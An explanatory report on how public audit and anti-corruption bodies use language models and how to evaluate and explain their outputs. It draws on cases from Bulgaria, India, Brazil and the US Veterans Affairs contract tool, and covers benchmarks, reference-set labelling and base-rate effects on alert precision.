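# Evaluating and explaining language model outputs in public audit and anti-corruption work

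## What language models do in audit and anti-corruption work

Integrity bodies are public institutions that audit spending or that prevent, detect or investigate corruption and fraud, such as national audit offices, anti-corruption agencies, inspectorates and competition authorities. Much of their work is reading documents. A single public tender produces a notice, a technical specification, bids, minutes of the evaluation committee, a contract and often several amendments, and an auditor checking whether the buyer followed the law has to read most of them. Some integrity bodies now use or test large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to predict the next piece of text, for part of this work. LLMs can search, sort and summarise documents, answer questions about them, and flag possible problems.

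A language model writes fluent answers, often with reasons, whether or not the answers are right. An audit or anti-corruption agency that wants to rely on them has to know how often they are wrong and be able to explain them to an auditor, the office under audit and sometimes a court. How hard this is depends on how the system produces an answer and how officials use it.

### How the systems produce an answer

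An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written p(next token | text so far). The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on internal values called parameters, often billions of them. Developers set these values by running the model on huge amounts of text and adjusting the parameters little by little so that its predictions come closer to the words that follow. They then train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings of answers, so that it responds to questions rather than just continuing the text.

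The model generates the value of a contract the same way it generates any other words, without looking it up, so a false figure can look exactly like a true one. The software also usually picks among the likelier tokens partly by chance, so the same question about the same file may produce different answers. Training stops at some date, and the parameters contain no information about contracts signed later.

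Retrieval-augmented generation supplies the missing documents when an auditor asks a question. Beforehand, the software splits the files in a document store into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and a separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meaning get similar lists. When the auditor types a question, the software converts it into an embedding too and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, q·d / (|q||d|), where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The software adds the best-matching passages, say ten, to the LLM's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them, and the LLM then predicts tokens as before.

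That last step explains why the method reduces errors without eliminating them. Instructing the model to stay within the passages makes a grounded answer more likely but does not guarantee one. Errors can also arise earlier, since a bad scan may garble a clause or the search may miss the annex that contains the decisive sentence. An answer can also cite a real passage that does not support it.

Older tools work differently, as a hypothetical example shows. A town invites bids for a road repair, gives bidders twelve days to respond, requires them to have an asphalt plant within 30 kilometres of the site, and receives one bid.

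A rule-based check compares the twelve days with the minimum in the procurement law and reports a breach if the number is too low. It gives the same result every time, and anyone can read the rule. India's audit office does something similar in its audits of the goods and services tax, where central and state offices run the same centrally validated SQL queries (instructions that pull records from a database), according to Business Standard's *CAG to launch portal in November to make entire audit process* (2025). But a rule needs a clean data field, and somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

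A statistical risk score weighs several features at once. A common form is logistic regression, where the score is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …. Each x records a feature of the tender, and each b is a weight fitted to past cases. With made-up weights of −3 for the constant, 1.2 for a single bidder and 0.9 for a short deadline, a tender with neither feature scores about 5%, and the town's tender, which has both, scores about 29%. Both features are red flags, signs associated with wrongdoing that do not prove it. The score moves the tender up the auditor's list but does not identify what is wrong with it. Machine-learning tools of this kind were used in integrity work before LLMs were. *Anti-corruption & public integrity*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes two: a tool of Lithuania's Special Investigation Service that looks for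 patterns of fraud and corruption risk around EU funds, and VigIA, which picks out high-risk public contracts for the city of Bogotá.

Both the rule and the score would miss the asphalt plant requirement unless someone had already created a data field for it. An LLM given the unedited specification can write that "the demand for a plant within 30 kilometres may restrict competition" without being told to look for asphalt plants. This is the main reason LLMs appeal to bodies whose evidence is in free text. However, these bodies lose the readable rule and the short list of weights, and the LLM's output may change with the wording of the question.

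### From document to sanction

A system's output goes through several steps before it affects anyone. The system processes a document and issues an alert, which flags a document, contract or person for a closer look. An official who takes that closer look may arrive at a finding, a conclusion that the official adopts and must support with evidence. The finding then goes into a published report or leads to a sanction, such as a fine, an order to repay money, a ban from future tenders or a referral to a prosecutor. Which of these follows depends on the body, since an audit office mostly reports, while a competition authority can often impose fines.

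Mistakes do more harm at each later stage of this chain. If the conversion of a scan turns "12 days" into "72 days", anyone who opens the page can correct it, but the error may mean that nobody ever does. A needless alert wastes a few hours of an auditor's time. A finding has consequences for the town, which will respond to it, so the auditor needs the exact clause, the rule it breaks, and facts that may not be in the file, such as how many asphalt plants lie within 30 kilometres and how far a lorry can carry hot asphalt before it cools. A sanction may penalise named people and firms, who have a right to contest it before a judge with no reason to trust the office's software. A published accusation also does damage that a later correction rarely undoes.

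The same sentence from an LLM can therefore be good enough as an alert but worthless as a finding. Hardly anyone would have confused the two with older tools, because a score of 29% does not look like a conclusion. An LLM's alert can include a legal argument and references, so it can look like an auditor's written finding before anyone has checked it.

### Systems in Bulgaria, India and Brazil

Bulgaria's National Audit Office developed ODIS with INSAIT, a computer science and AI institute at Sofia University, and is now bringing it into procurement audits, according to *Сметната палата въвежда разработен от INSAIT изкуствен интелект при одитите* (Атанасов, 5 November 2026). ODIS has been tested and is due to enter regular use in 2027. The first module checks whether procurement procedures were lawful. It runs on BgGPT, INSAIT's Bulgarian-language LLM, which is in its third version according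 to *Главчев пред ОИСР*, a May 2026 report in the newspaper 24 часа.

24 часа's *Сметната палата ще ползва изкуствен интелект при одити на обществени поръчки* describes the working steps. ODIS fetches the public file of a procedure from the national e-procurement platform, which contains the main parameters, requirements, templates, contracts and information on the bidders. It then proposes answers to the audit questions, with reasons and with references that let the auditor check them. It can also point to possible departures from the procurement law. The auditor reviews all this, adds further evidence where necessary, and alone decides whether there is a violation. The auditors' checklists, working papers and conclusions stay in an isolated environment without internet access. The process fits the pattern of retrieval-augmented generation. ODIS stops at the alert stage of the chain, though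 its output is close to a draft of the finding.

It is harder to tell how well ODIS works. The office reports successful tests in real conditions, but Fakti.bg, which relays the claim, gives neither the number of procedures tested nor an error rate. The office's president, Dimitar Glavchev, expects ODIS to halve the time needed to check a procedure, which now ranges from two days to more than a week. БТА's *ИНСАИТ и Сметната палата представиха пилотният проекти Одис за одит*, a news agency report on the first presentation, gave a larger potential saving at the pilot stage, three days out of four. Both figures are expectations of the people behind the project. Even a measured saving would not show whether the faster check catches as many violations as the slow one.

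The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), the country's national auditor, has instead started from its own past work. Kumar (2026) reports in *CAG to launch in-house LLM for auditors, boost efficiency in audits* that the Indian Institute of Technology Madras built the office's "LLM 2.0" on about 65,000 internal inspection reports, along with auditing standards and guidelines. That is roughly three years' output, since the CAG's offices write 20,000 to 25,000 such reports a year, according to ABP Live's *CAG Develops AI Tool To Spot Fraud, Cartels In Government Contracts* (2026). Auditors will type in simple queries and get answers from this material, in separate streams for compliance audits, financial audits and audits of public works. In the speech ABP Live covered, the head of the office also announced risk-scoring models and network analysis to find bid rotation and cartels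 in procurement, so auditors will have the LLM alongside statistical tools.

Parts of the description leave the design unclear. Kumar writes both that the model "has been trained on" the reports and that it will ingest their data. The difference matters because the model can link an answer to a source passage only if it retrieves the reports rather than answering from its parameters alone. The deputy comptroller, Krishnan Sangaran Subramanian, told reporters that the office would upload financial statements and let the LLM do the calculations, but also that auditors would not be able to upload anything. Perhaps the office loads the accounts centrally and the auditors only query them. He said the system is an aid for preliminary groundwork and cannot yet carry out an audit.

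The Indian model was still in development in February 2026, according to Bhardwaj's *CAG bets on AI, cyber audits and sovereign LLM*. The Tribune's *CAG set to deploy AI-based audit tools across departments* gave its unveiling date as 16 November 2026. At the close of that two-day event, the head of the audit office said its AI projects were ready for a rollout across India, according to Hindustan Times' *CAG develops AI tools for audits, projects ready for pan-India launch*. He did not mention the LLM specifically. The model is finished enough to launch, but there is no confirmation yet that auditors use it day to day.

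Brazil's ChatTCU, by contrast, is in use. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the federal government, developed it, and other institutions in Latin America are adapting it. The OECD describes it as an assistant that retrieves case information, interprets regulations and summarises findings. Some of these tasks are easier for a user to check than others. An auditor can verify a retrieved document by opening it, but an interpretation of a regulation may be wrong even if every quotation in it is right.

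The Court of Accounts of Amazonas, a state-level court in Brazil, has built a comparable assistant into its electronic case system. The assistant answers from the case file and always indicates its sources, so staff can go straight to the cited document, according to Em Tempo's *Assistente com IA do TCE-AM ganha destaque em encontro nacional de tecnologia* (2026). To prepare the assistant, the court processed about 10 million pages, many of them in unstructured files. It now covers more than 14,000 pending cases. These figures come from the court's own press office.

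Some institutions use general-purpose AI tools instead of building their own. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget, had given one to half its staff by November 2025 and planned to extend it to everyone by early 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030*. It is also considering running models on its own premises for work that requires strict confidentiality. A general-purpose assistant is quicker to introduce than an ODIS but harder to evaluate, because each member of staff uses it for different tasks.

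### How far adoption has gone

*The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, an OECD working paper by Heyaca and Pallotta from May 2026, gives the broadest recent account. It draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions across 14 countries and the European Union. According to Digital Watch's press summary of the paper, *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 67% of the institutions had a formal AI strategy, 80% had internal guidelines or policies, 87% offered training, and 87% had at least one AI tool in production. Another summary, *ОЕСР*, by the Ukrainian scientific information institute УкрІНТЕІ, matches it on strategy, guidelines and training but does not mention tools in production, so Digital Watch is the only source here for that figure.

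It is also the easiest of the four to misread. With 15 institutions, 87% means 13, and a difference of one institution changes any of these percentages by almost seven points. "AI tool" covers anomaly detection, satellite imagery and translation as well as LLMs that work on contracts, and one tool of limited scale is enough for an institution to count. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* is much more cautious in its summary, which says that adoption remains at an early stage and that there is a gap between pilot projects and operational use at scale. It attributes this to fragmented data systems, a shortage of in-house technical expertise and unfinished governance rules.

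Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues surveyed 557 external public auditors in European institutions and also found that adoption was at an early stage. In May 2026, Glavchev told his counterparts from OECD countries that systems like ODIS were still pilots in most of their countries, 24 часа reported. But the OECD held its consultations between March and July 2025, according to УкрІНТЕІ, before the Bulgarian tests and the Indian launch, so the percentages probably understate adoption at the end of 2026.

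For its 2024 paper, *Generative AI for anti‑corruption and integrity in government*, the OECD asked integrity bodies how they were using generative AI and LLMs and what difficulties they met. That paper covered only generative AI, and it included anti-corruption agencies and internal auditors as well as audit institutions. The 2026 paper covers all kinds of AI, but only in public audit institutions. Any difference between the two papers' figures could therefore result from the change in institutions or subject as easily as from two years of progress.

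### What people want when they ask for an explanation

Digital Watch reports that human oversight remains central in the audit institutions the OECD consulted, partly because the outputs of current systems are hard to explain. However, "explain" can mean at least four different requests, and a system may satisfy one and fail the others. Suppose an LLM has issued an alert on the town's road repair, warning that the requirement for an asphalt plant within 30 kilometres may restrict competition.

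An auditor will probably want a source trail, the recorded links from a statement back to the passages, data and steps that support it. Here, the trail would link to the clause about the asphalt plant in the technical specification and record which version of the file the system fetched and what question it received. The auditor could then confirm in a minute that the clause exists and that the alert reports it correctly, but not whether the clause is unlawful. The references in ODIS and in the Amazonas assistant are explanations of this kind.

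The town's lawyer will want a reason that justifies the conclusion by applying a rule to the facts. Suppose the law requires a buyer's requirements to be proportionate to the job, one plant lies within 30 kilometres and four more within 60, and asphalt from all five would arrive hot enough to lay. Then the 30-kilometre limit excluded bidders unnecessarily. If the asphalt would cool too much on the longer drive, the argument fails and the town was right to set the limit. In either case, the argument would be just as good if it came from an auditor who had never seen the alert.

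Someone deciding whether to trust the system on the next thousand tenders needs to know what caused the model's output. One way to find out is to change the input and see how the output changes. In a hypothetical test, a tester runs the town's file through the system twenty times, and it raises an alert about restricted competition in eighteen of them. When she deletes the asphalt clause, the alert still appears seventeen times, now citing a different requirement. When she restores the clause but replaces the winning firm's name with an invented one, the alert appears three times. In this example, the clause had little effect and the firm's name drove the output, perhaps because the name appears near reports of scandals in the training text.

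A citizen or a parliament may care less about a single alert than about the whole system: which model it uses and for what purpose, on what data, how the office tested it, and who answers for it. The Australian National Audit Office publishes a transparency statement of this kind. In the copy kept by ANU Cybernetics, the office lists three enterprise applications that use AI and mentions a trial of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. Few governments go further than individual statements. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 6 of 36 countries have an open register of the algorithms used in government, and 11 carry out audits after deployment. The town could learn from a register entry what kind of tool was used to check its tender, but nothing about the asphalt plant.

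The tester's result also shows the difference between a faithful explanation, which names what produced the output, and a plausible one, which convinces a reader whether or not it is faithful. People often confuse the two. An experienced auditor would find "The 30-kilometre requirement may restrict competition" plausible, but it is unfaithful because the alert hardly depended on the requirement. The faithful explanation would be "the file contains this firm's name", which no auditor would accept as grounds for anything.

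The clause may still be unlawful. If the auditor establishes that herself, her finding can rest on the source trail and the legal reason, and the false explanation of the alert does not undermine it. In other files, though, the system would keep raising alerts about that firm wherever it bids, and it would miss equally restrictive clauses in tenders won by firms whose names it has no associations with. An auditor would not discover this by checking each alert against its sources, however carefully.

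## What counts as a correct output

An auditor can only call an LLM's output wrong by comparing it with something. If the LLM extracts a price from a contract, the auditor can check it against the figure on the page. If it flags the town's asphalt clause, the auditor could compare the alert with another auditor's opinion, a court ruling years later, or the fact that only one firm bid, and these may conflict. An office therefore has to decide what the right answer would be for each task before it can count errors.

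### Four tasks and their scores

An LLM could, for example, extract the contract price from the road repair file, classify the asphalt clause as restrictive or harmless, raise an alert about the tender, or summarise the whole file.

Extraction is the easiest task to score. The correct output is the value in the document, and the usual score is exact match, the share of fields in which the system's value equals the reference value. But a file may contain several genuine prices, such as the estimate in the notice, the winning bid, the contract sum with tax and the sum after an amendment. Unless the question specifies which one, a system can copy a real figure and still be wrong. Exact match also counts a stray comma and a price a thousand times too high as equal errors. A per-field score can also overstate the quality of the complete records an auditor receives. If a system gets each of ten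 fields right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right in only about 60% of files (0.95¹⁰).

The correct output for a clause is the label that qualified people would choose under a written definition. Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is a poor score when one label is rare. If 12 clauses in 100 are restrictive, a system that labels none of them restrictive is 88% accurate. Evaluators therefore also report recall (R), the share of restrictive clauses that the system finds, and precision (P), the share of clauses it labels restrictive that are restrictive. They often combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). F1 weights precision and recall equally, although missing an unlawful clause and rereading a harmless one are rarely equally serious.

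An alert is correct if the file deserves a closer look, which depends partly on how much time the office has. Precision and recall apply here too, though precision also depends on how rare the true cases are. When a system ranks files by risk, evaluators often report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The ROC-AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag half the country's tenders, so an office that can check fifty files a month learns more from the precision of the top fifty. None of these scores shows whether the system raised an alert for a good reason. The town's alert would count as correct even though the system raised it because of the winning firm's name.

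A good summary contains only statements that the file supports and leaves out nothing the auditor needs. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, is a much cruder measure based on how much the summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1, for example, counts shared words. If the reference sentence is "The council did not approve the amendment" and the system writes "The council did approve the amendment", all six of the system's words appear among the seven in the reference. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 6/7 and the F1 version of ROUGE-1 is 0.92, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings. A better but slower test is for auditors to list the facts that any usable summary of the file must contain, count how many are missing, and check each statement in the summary against the documents.

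### Why corruption itself is hard to label

An anti-corruption agency would ideally test a system on tenders labelled "corrupt" or "clean", but such labels hardly exist, so testers have to use substitutes. Bribery and bid rigging are secret, proof can take years, and a conviction usually covers only a few of the transactions an official signed.

Red flags, such as a tender with a single bid, are the easiest substitute for confirmed corruption, because a computer can derive them from structured data for every tender. But a single bid may only mean that one firm makes the product, and a cartel can make a tender look competitive by submitting three sham bids. A system that matches these labels perfectly has learned to predict red flags, and how much corruption it finds depends on how accurately the flags indicate corruption.

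Proven cases are closer to what the agency cares about, but it has them only where somebody investigated, which can badly distort a test. In a made-up example, a region awards 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are rigged: 50 drew a single bid and 50 drew sham competing bids. Inspectors distrust single bids, so they check all 150 single-bid contracts and find the 50 rigged ones. They check only 34 of the other 850, or 4%, and find 2. The agency now has 52 proven cases. A system that flags every single-bid contract catches 50 of them, a recall of 96%, but its recall among all the rigged contracts is 50%. If a better system also flagged the 48 undetected cases, the test would count them as false positives, because the agency's records list them as clean.

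Random audits remove much of this bias because suspicion plays no part in choosing whom to audit. They also provide a baseline. *AI-Driven Corruption Risk Indicator Detection* (Peppes, Alexakis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ash, Galletta and Giommoni in which audits targeted by a machine-learning model would find 83.6% more corruption cases than random ones. But random audits still find only what auditors can detect, and few offices can afford many of them.

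Often the most practical option is to ask a narrower question that a qualified person can answer from the file and some technical facts, such as whether a requirement exceeds what the job needs. The label is then "restrictive clause", and the system's alerts should use the same term. If an office tests how well its system finds restrictive clauses and then announces that the system detects corruption, it is making a claim it has not tested.

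### What two benchmarks from 2026 measured

Peppes and colleagues used red flags as labels. They collected 34,297 procurement records, found accompanying text for 10,742 and kept 10,120 documents after cleaning. They derived the labels from the structured records, using four red flags: a single bidder, a procedure other than an open one, an award more than 20% above the estimate, and a tender period below the legal minimum. This gave 1,214 high-risk documents, or 12%. The team used 70% of the documents for training and 15% for choosing settings, and tested the models on the remaining 1,518.

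The three models were BERT-base-uncased, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3-base, all relatively small language models that classify text and do not write answers. BERT reached a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 74.2%, RoBERTa 82.4% and 80.7%, and DeBERTa 86.8% and 88.5%. DeBERTa's ROC-AUC was 0.904, against 0.812 for BERT.

These figures are less exact than they look because recall depends only on the high-risk documents, about 182 of the 1,518 in the test set. The margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is roughly ±1.96√(p(1−p)/n), or about ±5 percentage points for DeBERTa's recall. BERT is still clearly worse, but RoBERTa's range overlaps with DeBERTa's. Peppes and colleagues publish narrower confidence intervals for F1, and the width of those intervals matches a calculation that counts all 1,518 documents, most of which are not high risk.

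The choice of red flag also changed the result. DeBERTa's recall was 84.4% for non-open procedures and 81.2% for awards well above the estimate, while BERT's was 68.5% and 65.4%. Tender documents commonly state the type of procedure, so a model can succeed by reading it. The award price is not yet set when the buyer writes the specification, so the model has to predict it from hints. The team took its thresholds from earlier research and policy guidance and did not test others, so it is unclear how the scores would change if the threshold for awards were 10% or 30% above the estimate.

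*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from proven misconduct instead. It matches enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, with the filings of 84 companies. The benchmark has three tasks. In profit attribution (34 items), the model is given the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation, and must classify the explanation as right or wrong. In the misleading-passage task (294 items), it must classify a passage from a filing as misleading to investors or not. In fraud classification (295 items), it must assign a description of the misconduct to one of five categories, such as revenue timing or expense deferral.

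| Accuracy (%) | Profit attribution | Misleading passage | Fraud category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 4.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 6.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1 | 5.8 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 6.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 97.1 | 24.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100 | 5.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 97.1 | 9.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 4.1 | 50.5 |
| The same answer every time | 100 | 100 | 37.3 |

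The last row is simple arithmetic. All the material comes from enforcement cases, so every explanation in the profit task is wrong and every passage in the second task is misleading. A program that always answered "misleading" would get full marks on both, so the perfect scores in the first column are no evidence of skill. In the second column, the larger Qwen reasoning model flagged 72 of the 294 passages and GPT-5.5 flagged 12. Because the test contains no honest passages, it can't show whether Qwen was better at detecting misleading passages or just more likely to flag any passage.

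The labels also depend on facts that the models were not given. One passage, from the newspaper publisher Tribune, reports a 2% rise in revenue for 2002 but omits the SEC's finding that Tribune papers inflated their circulation figures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that the passage was not misleading, and an auditor with only those paragraphs would have had little reason to disagree. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models check for false claims but not for omissions. That may be true, but the task gave the models no source for the missing facts.

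Some correct answers had the wrong reasons. A passage from Premier Financial Bancorp gives total assets of $62 million and loans of $332 million. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both called the passage misleading because those figures cannot both be right. But the fraud consisted of fictitious loans and hidden loan losses, and the impossible total looks more like an error in the text than a sign of the fraud. ROUGE did not help separate good explanations from bad ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 for an explanation about the company MQ Associates that never mentioned the accounting scheme. It scored only 0.14 for a sound explanation in the classification task, where the reference answer was mostly a list of legal provisions.

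The F1 scores in *AuditFraudBench* also may not be comparable between models. GPT-5.5 and the 8B Qwen model without reasoning both have 4.1% accuracy on misleading passages, but their F1 scores are 0.039 and 0.078. The gap would arise if the Qwen score covers only the "misleading" label while the GPT score averages in a zero for the unused "not misleading" label. Comparing the accuracies avoids this problem.

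Neither benchmark shows how well the models now on sale would do. Peppes and colleagues tested no generative LLM and leave that comparison to future work. Liu and colleagues included no model from Anthropic or Google and no open model above 32 billion parameters. A newer model might well be better at sorting fraud into categories, but it would still lack the same evidence when judging the misleading passages, unless it could recall the scandal from its training data or search for the other filings.

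### Building a reference set

To measure how well a system works on its files, an office needs to score the outputs against its own reference set of documents labelled by qualified people. It should draw these documents from everything the system will process, including those that raise no alert. If auditors label only the alerts, they can calculate precision but will not find the cases the system missed.

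A purely random sample may contain too few restrictive clauses to measure recall precisely. A recall of 80% measured on 50 true cases has a margin of about 11 points either way, by the formula above. The office can oversample likely cases if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it has 2,000 single-bid tenders and 8,000 others, and labels 400 from each group. The auditors find restrictive clauses in 80 of the single-bid tenders, and the system catches 72 of them. In the other group they find 8, and the system catches 4. The raw recall is 76 out of 88, or 86%. But each labelled single-bid tender represents five tenders, and each of the others represents twenty. The weighted recall is (72 × 5 + 4 × 20)/(80 × 5 + 8 × 20), or 440/560, which is 79%.

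Two auditors should then label each document independently, without seeing the system's output or each other's labels. Some of their agreement will be luck, especially when most clauses are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each auditor kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels at random. Suppose auditors A and B label 200 clauses:

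| | B: restrictive | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: restrictive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: harmless | 14 | 156 | 170 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The two auditors agree on 176 of the 200 clauses, so pₒ = 0.88. Auditor A calls 15% of the clauses restrictive and B calls 17% restrictive, so pₑ = 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 = 0.731. Kappa is 0.149/0.269, or about 0.55. Despite the 88% overall agreement, they agree on only 20 of the 44 clauses that at least one of them calls restrictive. When two experts differ this much, a system that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily made a mistake.

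A third, senior auditor labels the 24 disputed clauses and records the reasons. These belong in the labelling guide because they usually reveal a question the definition left open, such as whether a distance limit is restrictive if enough firms fall within it. The two auditors then label a fresh batch using the improved guide. If kappa stays low, the definition may be unusable, and a better model will not fix that. Some clauses will remain arguable. Marking them as arguable and reporting the score with and without them is more honest than forcing a label.

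The office should divide the finished set in two. Developers use one part to improve the prompt and other settings, and the other stays locked until the final test. If they keep adjusting the prompt after looking at the locked part, the score on that part will rise whether or not the system improves on new files.

The model may also have seen the test documents, or the answers, during training. The enforcement releases in *AuditFraudBench* are public, and some of the cases are more than twenty years old, so they may well have been in the tested models' training data. Memory evidently did not help GPT-5.5 much on the misleading passages, though. India's audit office has this problem with its own LLM, which draws on the office's past inspection reports. A test on those reports would partly measure recall of old conclusions. Files created after the model's training ended are the safest test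 material, and unpublished ones are the next best. Testers can also change the names, dates and amounts in an older file. If the score drops even though the legal question is the same, the model was probably relying on memory or on associations with the names.

The test files should be in the office's working language. Peppes and colleagues removed every document not in English, so their scores are weak evidence of how a system would handle a Bulgarian or Portuguese tender. Translating the test set into English would make scoring easier but would hide errors in legal terms and number formats. In much of Europe "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty, but a system may apply the English convention and read it as one and a quarter.

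Scans need a separate test. The benchmark builders had good reasons to clean up their data, and Liu and colleagues discarded files without readable text, but an audit office has to work with whatever the town sends. Testers can print and scan digital documents with known answers, then run both versions through the system. Any difference in the score comes from the scan. The character error rate, a common measure of scan quality, can't replace this test because it doesn't reflect how much each error matters. One wrong character on a page of 3,000 is an error rate of 0.03%, even if it changes a deadline from 12 days to 72. The office should report results for scanned and digital files separately, since a good average may hide failures on the scans.

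### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

A US case shows what happens without such tests. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, and wrote an LLM tool to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that he had no experience in health care or government and finished the first version on his second day. Lavingia writes in *DOGE Days* that an executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and that the VA had more than 90,000 active ones. His tool labelled over 2,000 of them "munchable". GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how a source gave the reporters the code and some of the first results, so they could compare the instructions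 with the outputs.

The tool ran an older OpenAI model on each document twice, each time giving it only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. On the first pass, the model had to extract ten items, including the vendor and the total contract value, and write "Not found" for any that were missing. On the second, it had to decide whether the contract was "munchable". The Orlando Advocate's reprint of *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* includes the prompts, which contain the criteria. Contracts for direct patient care were to be kept, as were those for "necessary consultants" whose work VA staff could not take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were munchable, as were diversity programmes and anything that employees could easily do themselves.

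The model's clearest errors were in contract values. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model had sometimes received an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked up an unrelated number from the page. Correct values were available in USASpending, a public database, and checking 100 randomly chosen contracts against it would have revealed the fault. Even if only one contract in twenty had been affected, the chance of a sample that size missing the fault would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Sorting the output by value would have been quicker still, because the same figure would have appeared about 1,100 times in a row. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

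The VA also gave Congress badly wrong contract values, though the LLM may have had nothing to do with them. One contract it reported at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million, according to the inspector general's review described in Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). Officials blamed staff unfamiliar with contracting terms and a dashboard that miscalculated values. The same comparison with contract records would have caught these errors.

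The 10,000-character limit needed a different check, which the labellers could have done by marking where in each contract they found the evidence for their decision. If much of that evidence came after the cut-off, rewording the prompt could not have made up for the missing pages. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages were very unlikely to mention diversity work, which may be why the tool flagged so few contracts on that ground.

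In one case the first pass returned "Not found" for every field, and the model still labeled the contract "munchable" because it found no evidence of clinical support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. Testing the model on a blank page or a cover sheet would have quickly exposed this problem, because the only correct output in either case is that the text is insufficient. The printed criteria allowed "N/A" for contract modifications but had no equivalent for missing information.

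The criteria would probably have failed the test with two labellers. The model marked several contracts for internet service as munchable on the grounds that they were far from clinical care and staff could perhaps do the work. One contracting officer might agree, while another would object that a hospital cannot run without internet service. A low kappa on a hundred contracts would have shown that "direct patient care" needed a better definition before anyone ran the model. The prompt also told the model to consider whether maintenance prices seemed reasonable. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, said this was hard even for a person to judge. If the labellers cannot answer a question from the text supplied, the developer should supply more information or drop the question.

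In other cases the instructions were clear, but the model did not follow them. The prompt listed 17 kinds of audit, inspection and compliance work as exempt, including compliance audits of medical billing, yet the tool flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". A test on 17 known contracts, one for each exemption, would have been easy to repeat after every change to the prompt.

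ProPublica found that DOGE staff had corrected the prompt's past errors only for contracts the tool should have flagged but missed. Lavingia thought these corrections probably came from a session in which a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. A locked set that included contracts the hospitals needed would have shown how many of those each correction added to the list. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancellation and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output.

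## Error rates when wrongdoing is rare

With a good reference set, an office can measure its system's recall and its specificity, the share of harmless cases that the system does not flag. The precision of the system's alerts also depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything the system reads. When wrongdoing is rare, even an accurate system raises mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

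Suppose an office uses an LLM to screen 100,000 contracts for a violation that 1% of them contain. The system has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The system misses 100 cases, and only 900 of its 5,850 alerts are true, a precision of about 15%. Most alerts are false because there are 99 harmless contracts for every true case, so a 5% error rate on harmless contracts produces 4,950 false alerts.

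The general formula follows from the same table. With recall R, specificity S and base rate b, true alerts make up Rb of all contracts and false alerts make up (1 − S)(1 − b). Precision is therefore

P = Rb / (Rb + (1 − S)(1 − b)),

which here is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154.

Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to 990 and lift precision to 48%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at Pinterest, where an LLM labels samples of content to measure how often users see material that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are false. The team therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives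 while keeping recall above a set level.

Precision measured on a test set also does not carry over to real use if the base rates differ. The system in the example would have a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the contracts were true cases. The best model in Peppes and colleagues' benchmark had a precision of 86.8% when 12% of the documents were high-risk. With the same recall and specificity, its precision would be about 33% if only 1% of the documents were high-risk.

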